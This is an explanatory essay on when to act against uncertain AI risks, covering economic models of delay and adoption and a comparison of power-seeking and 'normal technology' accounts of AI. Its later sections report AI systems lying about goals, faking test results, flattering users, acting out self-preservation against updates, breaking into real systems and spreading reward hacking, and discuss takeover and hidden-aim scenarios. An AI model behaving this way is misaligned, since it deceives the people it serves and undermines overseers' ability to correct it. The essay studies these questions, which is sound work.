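|---|---|
| 6% | More than 22% |
| 10% | More than 55% |
| 30% | More than 88% |
| 50% | More than 95% |

When the harm is likely, the official will probably have to pay for the measure anyway, so she has less to gain by finding out first.

Real evidence is rarely perfect. Say that the later test never gives a false alarm but misses half of the real dangers, and that late action would prevent 90 percent of the loss. Waiting then costs:

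0.10 × [0.5 × (5 + 10) + 0.5 × 100] = 5.75

Acting now is better, even though acting late would work nearly as well. A reassuring test result lowers the official's credence in the danger to about 5.3 percent, just below the 5.6 percent needed to justify the late measure. She will then sensibly do nothing, and in half of the cases where the danger is real, she will suffer the full loss. Waiting would be better only if the test caught more than 59 percent of real dangers.

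When the National Academy of Sciences advised in 1976 that regulators could wait two years before acting on CFCs, it in effect assumed that d was very close to 1. The actual delay was much longer, and d for that delay turned out to be far lower.

### Harms and precautions that people can't undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more can be a reason not to do something irreversible, even for people who don't mind taking risks.

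In an invented example, a valley will be worth 10 units as farmland over the next decade and 7 as wilderness. In the decade after that, the farmland will again be worth 10, while the wilderness has a 30 percent chance of being worth 24 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Nobody can turn farmland back into wilderness. Plowing now brings 20 units over the two decades, and waiting ten years to plow brings 17, so someone who overlooks that she may learn the wilderness's later value while she waits will plow now.

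But suppose the owner will know by then what the wilderness is worth. The owner can then keep it if it is valuable and plow it if it isn't, which brings 7 + 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 10 = 21.2 units. Leaving the valley alone is now the better choice. Economists call the difference of 4.2 units between 21.2 and 17 its quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when better evidence is on its way. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is only 1.2 units here because without the information the owner would have plowed and earned 20.

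People often cite irreversibility to support precaution, since releasing a gas that stays in the air for a century is hard to undo, but precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. In the 1990s the economist Charles Kolstad made the same point about climate policy. A country that builds expensive equipment to cut its emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to delay building the equipment as well as a reason to delay the emissions.

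In the running example, the official had to pay all 5 units at the start. Suppose instead that the measure costs 1 unit now and another 4 only if the evidence confirms the danger, and that it still prevents the whole loss. Acting now has an expected cost of 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.4 units, and waiting is better only if late action would prevent more than 91 percent of the loss. It makes sense to take a precaution much earlier if it is cheap to cancel. The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA were mostly like this, since the National Institutes of Health could relax them as reassuring results came in.

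Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied whether people should take more precautions now because they expect to learn more later. They considered a product that may cause damage in the future, while science gradually reveals how much. Better science has two opposite effects. People can consume a little more now because they will be able to adjust their later consumption to the actual danger. But how much they can safely consume later depends on what scientists find, so a prudent person consumes less now in case the news is bad.

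Gollier, Jullien and Treich found that expected progress leads to more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Economists define both from the curve u that shows how much satisfaction a given level of consumption brings:

Risk aversion = −u″ ÷ u′

Prudence = −u‴ ÷ u″

With the formula economists most often use, u(c) = c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), risk aversion is γ ÷ c and prudence is (γ + 1) ÷ c. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. Many economists think γ is above 1. If they are right, expecting to learn more is a reason for less prevention today, unless the harm is irreversible enough to outweigh this effect. This result doesn't determine how much prevention is right overall, and a very risk-averse person may still want a great deal of it.

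### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a problem of timing. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the running example, the test gets better over time but d gets smaller, so there may never be a date when the evidence is good and late action still works.

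*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes a similar dilemma in which governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act early, but may no longer be able to do much if they act late. The essay adds that AI capabilities advance in months, while earlier technologies took decades to spread.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to make sacrifices for that flexibility before knowing whether it will be useful. Improving the test also helps. For example, the biologists who gave mice bacteria containing virus DNA got an answer without waiting for an accident.

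### Worry that people can see coming

People who decide to wait sometimes expect the evidence to make them more worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this kind of pattern in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. A company releases an impressive new AI model, such as GPT-4, and many people who hadn't been concerned about catastrophe from AI become much more concerned. He accepts that this can be reasonable if the progress surprised them, or if they learned something else unexpected, such as that experts were resigning over the risk. But it makes less sense if they had seen the progress coming.

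The reason is a simple consequence of Bayes's rule. A person's credence now has to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

P(H) = sum over E of P(E) × P(H | E)

The imperfect test in the running example follows this rule. There is a 5 percent chance that it will detect the danger and raise the official's credence to 100 percent, and a 95 percent chance that it will lower her credence to about 5.3 percent. The average is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5.3, or 10 percent, which is where she started. Her credence will probably fall slightly and might rise a lot, but she can't expect it to rise on average.

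Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 5 percent. She is 90 percent sure that much more capable models will appear next year, and she expects to raise her estimate to 20 percent when they do. These figures are inconsistent. Even if her estimate would fall to zero without those models, the weighted average is 18 percent, so that is the lowest estimate she can reasonably hold today. If a protective measure is worth taking at 15 percent, she already has reason to take it.

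The rule also limits how alarmed anyone can expect to become. Someone whose credence is 10 percent can't think there is more than a 20 percent chance that her credence will ever reach 50 percent. Likewise, someone who is sure that next year's safety tests will reassure her should lower her credence now.

The rule applies only to a person's expectations about her own credence. Her friends may correctly predict that she will become more worried, because they know something she doesn't. The rule also allows her to plan on acting later if, for example, the measure will soon be cheaper, since that plan doesn't require her to expect her credence to change.

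### Learning about AI with time or through use

Economists have applied the same ideas to how quickly a society should adopt AI when it might prove harmful. They reach different conclusions largely because they assume different things about where the evidence comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", after which it does more harm than good and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage it then does. People learn about the risk only from the fact that no disaster has happened yet, and they learn just as quickly whether or not they use the technology.

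A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. In the main example, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of occurring at some point. If it is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. By Bayes's rule, the 20 percent probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to start slowly in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speed up as confidence grows. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, adoption is complete after about 40 years.

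If the technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Counterintuitively, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because it increases the damage a disaster would do and makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit. Private firms adopt too quickly in this model if they don't bear all the losses from a disaster.

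Acemoglu and Lensman caution that the numbers are hugely uncertain, and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They also make the same assumption about learning that Arrow and Fisher made about the wilderness. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains that the original argument for preservation assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land.

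Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his model, people discover the harm only by using AI, and heavier use makes discovery more likely. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 unit per period but does 5 units of damage if AI is harmful, and that results in the second period count 0.9 times as much as results in the first. Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent.

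If the chance of harm is 30 percent, using AI fully for one period has an expected loss of 0.5 units. But people then learn whether AI is harmful. If they can stop when it is, and carry on in the 70 percent of cases where it isn't, the expected total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.13 units. Trying AI is therefore worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. Learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 20 percent to about 32 percent.

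The result changes if people can't stop using AI once they adopt it. At 30 percent, they should not adopt it at all. At 15 percent, they would adopt it everywhere if no more evidence were coming, but the chance to learn means they should begin with about 73 percent of full use. At 21 percent, they should begin with about 47 percent in order to learn, even though they would avoid AI if no more evidence were coming. The table shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption in general. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without the prospect of more evidence.

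| Where the evidence comes from | If people can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Faster adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Time or laboratory research | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Both assumptions fit some harms. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the lab, as many drugs do. They are less informative when people change their behavior in response to the product, as students may when they can use AI for their homework. He is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which people can reasonably be expected to notice and react to.

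Gans's model is much less convincing for slow or catastrophic harms. In it, full use reveals the truth by the end of the first period, but millions of people used asbestos and the cancers still took about 40 years to appear. People also can't use what they learn from a catastrophe that they don't survive or can't reverse. In a later paper, Gans finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, but liability requires a victim who can sue and a firm that can pay.

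*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both sources of evidence. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology at each date, and it can't scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it captures much of the gain or escapes some of the harm. The regulator gets her best guarantee from a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date, which she raises faster or more slowly as she learns.

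The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society's expected outcome is then at least as good as if she did control it, whatever the firm knows. The firm is more willing to take risks than society, so it would stay below the cap only when the case for holding back was strong enough to benefit society too. Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon partway through. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for fixed quotas that tighten or loosen with the evidence.

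The proof doesn't settle how high the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this to public debate. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is a fair argument for learning through use, but the first is weaker. Many signatories feared systems far more capable than those of 2023 and would have expected little harm before such systems existed. Like the failure to measure ozone loss in the 1970s, the absence of harm so far does little to show which side is right.

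### Delay that makes AI safer

Delay can give researchers time to reduce a danger as well as to find out whether it exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. In the model, a regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling, but can allow only 12 months of delay before a rival catches up.

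In Gan's example, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as permitted, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, so the total is about 17 months. Development may last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the time limit.

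Gan suggests doing the safety research first and then following the original development path. This causes less delay than it seems to, because the company's computing power grows fourfold each year. If it starts a year late, it can match its original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

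These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The more reliable lesson is that a pause is worthwhile only if it removes more future danger than people face while it lasts. A pause stops the risk from building stronger models, but models already in use can still do harm. If safety research accomplishes little, even a long pause may not help much.

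In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. He compares developing such an AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with a successful superintelligence, launching it at once increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

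That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's more useful question is how long to wait while the risk falls. In a rough version of his model, someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. If the risk is 50 percent, waiting a year lowers it to 45 percent and raises her chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 50 percent to about 54 percent (0.975 × 55). If the risk is 20 percent, her chance is about 80 percent either way, so she gains nothing by waiting longer. The risk takes almost nine years to fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, so she should wait that long if it starts at 50.

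In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is under ten years. It is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. He often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it, because he assumes researchers will learn fastest when they can study the finished system.

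A launch at 20 percent risk looks acceptable here only because the model is limited to people now alive. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the perspective that also counts future generations, and that an overall verdict would have to include other factors. In 2003 he argued that, from that perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

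The result also depends on how much people value very large gains. Bostrom assumes that the value of each extra year of life declines only slowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead considers faster growth in consumption, using a formula like the one for γ above. When γ is above 1, each further increase in wealth matters so much less than the last that a planner should accept hardly any risk of extinction, however fast the economy would grow. When γ is 1 or less, she should accept much more risk, and more still if growth would be faster.

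Bostrom also considers what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers can test it as they make it safer. They should then decide in advance which results would justify a launch and which would require more work, rather than set a fixed launch date. In his model, this leads to early launches when the system keeps passing and late ones when it keeps failing. The tests are crude and often can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they are still worth running if the people in charge are willing to wait when the system fails.

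## How well the AI risk models stand as theories

How long to delay a dangerous AI depends on how dangerous it is, and most of the disagreement about the danger is between two accounts of where the technology is going. In the first, AI systems become more capable than people, pursue aims nobody chose for them, and take control. In the second, AI is a powerful technology that people will adopt over decades and can control with familiar methods. Critics have called the first account unscientific, and it is fair to ask whether the second is any more scientific.

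*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that most work on AI risk either traces the steps from a hazard to a harm or tries to estimate the risk, but doesn't combine the two. For instance, companies often measure what an AI system can do, but those measurements are an input to a risk model, not an estimate of the risk. Both of the main accounts of AI risk are more useful for the steps they trace than for their numerical estimates.

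### The power-seeking model

Joe Carlsmith set out a careful version of the first account in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave a more extreme one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Put together, the argument runs:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, business strategy and hacking. (Future, though people can measure progress towards it now.)
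2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use them. (Present and future.)
3. Current training methods don't let developers reliably choose an AI system's aims, or check what they are. (Present.)
4. Power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any aim, so capable systems with unintended aims will tend to seek them. (Partly present, since people can look for early signs.)
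5. Developers will deploy some of these systems anyway, because they seem to behave well enough. (Future.)
6. The systems will be able to defeat attempts to stop them. (Future.)
7. The loss of control will be permanent and disastrous. (Future.)

Carlsmith thinks that each step might fail and concludes only that the risk is serious. Yudkowsky and Soares think that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and this conclusion needs much more support. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reduce Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to four claims: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, it won't be aligned with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and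 the first lethal failure will be final. All four have to be true, so to be 95 percent sure of the conclusion on these grounds, a person would need to be almost 99 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it.

Most of the dispute is about AI systems' aims. Developers train a system by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's billions of numbers so that its outputs score better. They choose the examples and the scoring, but they don't write the system's aims into it, and nobody can yet determine those aims from the finished numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and it gave them drives that usually led them to have children. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply. An AI system might likewise learn drives that match its developers' wishes during training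 but stop matching them once it has more power.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct this. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two minds very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, while two very good at getting what they want may want quite different things.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI system with unintended aims might come to seek power. The usual explanation is that a capable system pursues certain subgoals because they are useful for almost any objective. The paper adds that systems trained on human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The difference matters when interpreting evidence, because an AI system that resists being switched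 off might be protecting its aims or imitating people and fictional robots in the text it learned from.

### The normal-technology model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the rival account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their argument also has premises:

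1. Inventing a technique, building products from it and getting people to rely on them are separate steps, and the last is slow because people, organizations and laws change slowly. (Past and present.)
2. Organizations won't let AI systems control anything important until the systems have proved reliable in less important work. (Present and future.)
3. Intelligence by itself brings limited power. People already extend their abilities with tools, including AI, and some tasks leave little room to do better than trained people. (Mostly future.)
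4. People can control AI systems without being sure of their aims, by monitoring them, limiting their access and using other AI systems to check them. (Present and future.)

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades, and that a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own aims is a speculative risk. They accept that systems sometimes deceive people but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They are more worried about accidents, misuse and the concentration of power.

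The premise about slow adoption has good historical support. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. But slow adoption alone doesn't make AI safe, because a few extremely capable systems in one company's data center could be dangerous even if most businesses had barely started to use AI. The conclusion about safety therefore depends mainly on the other three premises, which have less evidence behind them.

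The model is also hard to test quickly, because a year or two of evidence can't refute a forecast about decades, and rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't contradict a claim about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor did make some bolder predictions, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events like elections. They deserve credit for this, because if that prediction clearly failed, it would weaken the premise that intelligence brings limited power.

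### The charge that the power-seeking model can't be tested

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the sharpest criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but their arguments still deserve attention.

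They argue that a theory about how training shapes aims should make testable predictions about existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, but if the theory only makes predictions about superintelligence, nobody can find out that it is wrong until it is too late. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language-based systems nor how easily developers could make them friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with all this from the start.

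Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of the supplement. It includes six cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and left itself secret notes during tests.
- In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten AI systems acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
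- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking the results of tests.
- xAI's chatbot Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, even though the same systems would say, if asked, that this was harmful.

They think that "alien" drives explain these cases better than the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and his coauthors reply that the behavior is human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

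Whether the drives are alien or human matters less than either side suggests, because the power-seeking model requires aims that conflict with human control, and there are plenty of human examples of such aims. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims might be a disaster too. S.K. similarly argues in a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, that if AI systems have human drives, keeping them good could be as hard as keeping a nation from turning to Nazism.

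Another commenter defends theoretical arguments in general, saying that if a dangerous behavior won't appear until AI systems are very capable, it makes little sense to reject an argument about it because nobody has seen it yet. This is correct. An engineer can show that a bridge will collapse under a 60-ton truck even though every car so far has crossed it safely. But her argument is convincing because people can check the strength of the steel and the weight of the truck. A theoretical argument about AI is likewise only as good as its premises, and researchers should test the ones about present systems now.

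An observation that both models predict can still test them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the power-seeking model gives a 95 percent chance that misbehavior like the six cases would have appeared by 2025, while its rival gives 80 percent. Seeing the misbehavior multiplies the odds in favor of the power-seeking model by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Not seeing it would have multiplied them by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or a quarter. The model could therefore have failed the test, though passing it added very little support. Yudkowsky and Soares might not have changed their minds if the systems had behaved perfectly, but that would have been a fault in them and not in the theory.

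The model has also had some success in predicting AI behavior, not just explaining it afterwards. Barrett and colleagues list Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) among the evidence for it. The paper argued that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and signs of such behavior appeared in tests more than fifteen years later. Lakatos would have counted that in the model's favor, though its failure to predict helpful chatbots counts against it.

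Yudkowsky and Soares are less consistent about which evidence matters. They say that good behavior proves little because developers trained the systems to look friendly, which is a fair reason to pay special attention to bad behavior in unusual conditions. But they also say that lessons from today's systems may not carry over to superintelligence, and this weakens their six cases as much as it weakens the evidence from good behavior.

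*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply to the essay, concludes that an unfalsifiable argument may still be right, and that people's estimates depend heavily on their priors and on how much they trust theory. Its author is optimistic that developers will solve the problem step by step, but still thinks safety work is important. This reading of the dispute seems sensible. The lack of tests for the later premises is a good reason not to be nearly certain of the conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

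### Is evolution a good comparison?

Barnett and his coauthors make a strong objection to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains a tiny fraction of what ends up in a brain and nothing that a person learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter in the system. They think gradient descent is more like how a person learns during life. They note that someone raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in that case training does produce the values it was meant to teach.

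Learning during life isn't a very reassuring comparison either. S.K. observes that cultures have also condemned sex outside marriage, with mixed results. People usually learn to say what their society approves of, but are less reliable about doing it when tempted.

More importantly, finer control helps only if the scoring rewards the right thing. A developer who wants working programs may reward an AI system whenever its program passes a set of tests. Gradient descent is very good at finding whatever passes, which can include faking the results. According to S.K., ChatGPT's flattery arose similarly, because users liked it, although OpenAI's written rules forbade it. In cases like these, developers rewarded behavior they didn't want. Evolution shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but it doesn't show how often gradient descent will do so, and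 the book relies on it too heavily.

Another reason to doubt that the aims will be very strange comes from how AI systems are trained. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the book's core argument, points out that developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. The systems therefore probably learn fairly human versions of ideas like helpfulness early on, and later training can build on these. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that even if an AI system has a good concept of goodness, nobody knows how to make it pursue that concept and nothing else. They are right that understanding a concept is different from pursuing it. But if a system already has the right concept, training has a much easier target than it would in a system that had never learned from human writing.

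### Will people get more than one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and a time after. They argue that developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work on the first try afterward. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, in which people can notice problems and fix them. They say chatbots became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched what went wrong and corrected it.

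*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely friendly review of the book, argues that by the time anyone builds superintelligence, researchers will have worked with AI much stronger than today's and will be more used to seeing it do harmful things they didn't intend. The reviewer calls the book's first two parts the best general introduction to the problem, but isn't persuaded of its thesis because the book hardly discusses this period. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier also complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

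Gradual progress helps only if the early failures resemble the later ones. Chlorine over Antarctica rose gradually, but the ozone didn't respond until the chlorine passed a threshold. S.K. and the book both warn that an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could win. But for there to be no warning, every system in a long series would have to hide its aims well, including the early ones with little skill at it. The failures of 2025 and 2026 suggest that clumsy systems give some warning, but they don't show that skilled ones will.

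The two sides may be closer on the facts than they sound. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to analyze arguments from a popular series of podcast interviews, including 209 conclusions about AI's threat to human existence. They found that opponents seldom disagreed about current facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic one, largely agreed about the technology of the day but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. New evidence can help settle these questions, unlike disputes over values, though the evidence on recovery may come very late.

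### What has happened so far

Two findings from late 2026 test the models harder than the book's six cases do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four occasions when its AI systems broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the AI systems that everything was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the AI systems discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

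This supports the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the conduct developers want. It gives much less support to the idea that the systems have secret aims of their own, since they were pursuing tasks people had set them. It also counts against the normal-technology model, on which organizations give AI systems important access only after the systems have earned it, because these systems got their access by accident. Still, people found the problem and no lasting loss of control followed, as that model predicts.

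In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. That an agent behaves well alone is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well in a group. The finding fits Barnett's view that AI failings are human ones, because people also copy others who cheat, but cheating could still spread when thousands of agents are used together.

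Skeptics' predictions have also had mixed results. According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the same online supplement, LeCun said in 2023 that AI companies would never connect such systems to the internet and let them do whatever they wanted. Companies have since sold many AI agents that act online. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that human researchers had made every major recent advance in AI and that no machine had ever kept improving itself. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated, its AI was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI's contribution to its own improvement is no longer small, though this is not a runaway process.

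El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an "intelligence explosion" should make people more skeptical of one. But I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, expected it only after someone built a machine more intelligent than any person. The lack of an explosion before such a machine exists is therefore almost no evidence about what would happen once it did.

The table compares the main predictions with what people had observed by late 2026. The adoption figure comes from Census Bureau surveys that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

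| Said in advance | Observed by late 2026 | How strongly it separates the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking: AI systems will deceive people or protect themselves when this serves their aims | Several did so in tests, but rarely in ordinary use | Weakly, for power-seeking; imitation of human writing could also explain it |
| Power-seeking: systems will depart from their developers' intentions in unusual conditions | Systems faked test results, fed delusions and broke into real computer systems | Weakly, for power-seeking; the rival model also allows for such failures |
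| Power-seeking: developers will deploy systems that they can't fully control | Companies sell agents that act online | Weakly, for power-seeking, though strongly against LeCun's forecast |
| Normal technology: adoption will be slow | A quarter of US businesses use AI, and use at work is rising gradually | Hardly at all; a takeover wouldn't require wide adoption |
| Normal technology: systems will get important access only after proving reliable | Some reached real outside systems by mistake | Moderately, against normal technology |
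| Normal technology: people will find failures and correct them | Developers have made chatbots more obedient, and Anthropic found and disclosed its incidents | Weakly to moderately, for normal technology |
| Power-seeking: superhuman systems will take permanent control | Nobody has built systems that capable | Not at all |

Most of these observations are weak evidence because they are compatible with both models. Suppose incidents like Anthropic's had an 80 percent chance of happening if the power-seeking model is right and a 50 percent chance if it is wrong. Someone who gave the model a 20 percent chance of being right should then raise that to about 29 percent. Repeating this update for faked tests, flattery and every other failure as if each were independent would be a mistake. They may all reflect the same fault in how developers reward AI systems, much as Wegener's evidence from fossils,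 rocks and ancient climates overlapped.

### How much good behavior proves

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that most AI systems are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. Millions of people use them every day, often for tasks nobody prepared the systems for, and Barnett and colleagues think this should count heavily. To them, suspecting that friendly systems are secretly hostile is like suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

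The comparison is unfair in one respect. We trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about people who bake, and because nobody produced her behavior by adjusting her brain, as training adjusts an AI system. But Barnett and his coauthors are right that a suspicion needs some support. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most of the goals that could produce friendly behavior would turn out badly if an AI system pursued them hard enough. Training doesn't pick goals at random, however, so we can't infer much about how likely the bad ones are from how many there are.

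Good behavior from an AI system is reassuring, but it can't distinguish good aims from well-hidden bad ones, just as the phases of Venus couldn't distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance that training produces roughly the intended aims, 30 percent that it produces bad aims that are visible in the system's behavior, and 30 percent that it produces bad aims that the system hides. Suppose also that good behavior is 90 percent likely with intended or hidden bad aims and 30 percent likely with visible bad aims. After seeing good behavior, this person should raise the probability of intended aims to 50 percent, lower that of visible bad aims to 12.5 percent, and raise that of hidden bad aims to 37.5 percent. The total probability of bad aims falls from 60 percent to 50 percent.

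An estimate of 30 percent looks far too high for well-hidden bad aims in the systems of 2026. Their misbehavior in tests was often easy to spot, and it is hard to believe that they could all hide such aims across millions of conversations. The worry is more reasonable for later systems that are better at recognizing tests.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains why a high success rate isn't enough to show that a system is safe. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it won't do something, even under pressure, so rare failures are more informative than the average. If a system completes a million tasks without a serious failure, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in a million for tasks of that kind. At a billion tasks a day, that would still allow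 up to 3,000 serious failures daily. The result also doesn't show how the system would behave in conditions it hasn't met, such as having a real chance to escape human control.

### How the kind of evidence changes

Barrett and his colleagues wanted to know what it takes for a decision-maker to understand an AI system well enough to approve it. They tried their method on an imaginary robotics company and then, as a stress test, on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that evidence doesn't run out as uncertainty grows, but it changes type. Barrett and colleagues describe four situations:

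| The system in question | Main evidence | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and people can test it thoroughly | Measurements of the system itself | The answer |
| Exists, but its uses are too varied to test them all | Limited tests, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer |
| Doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | Earlier versions, components and mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable by precedent |
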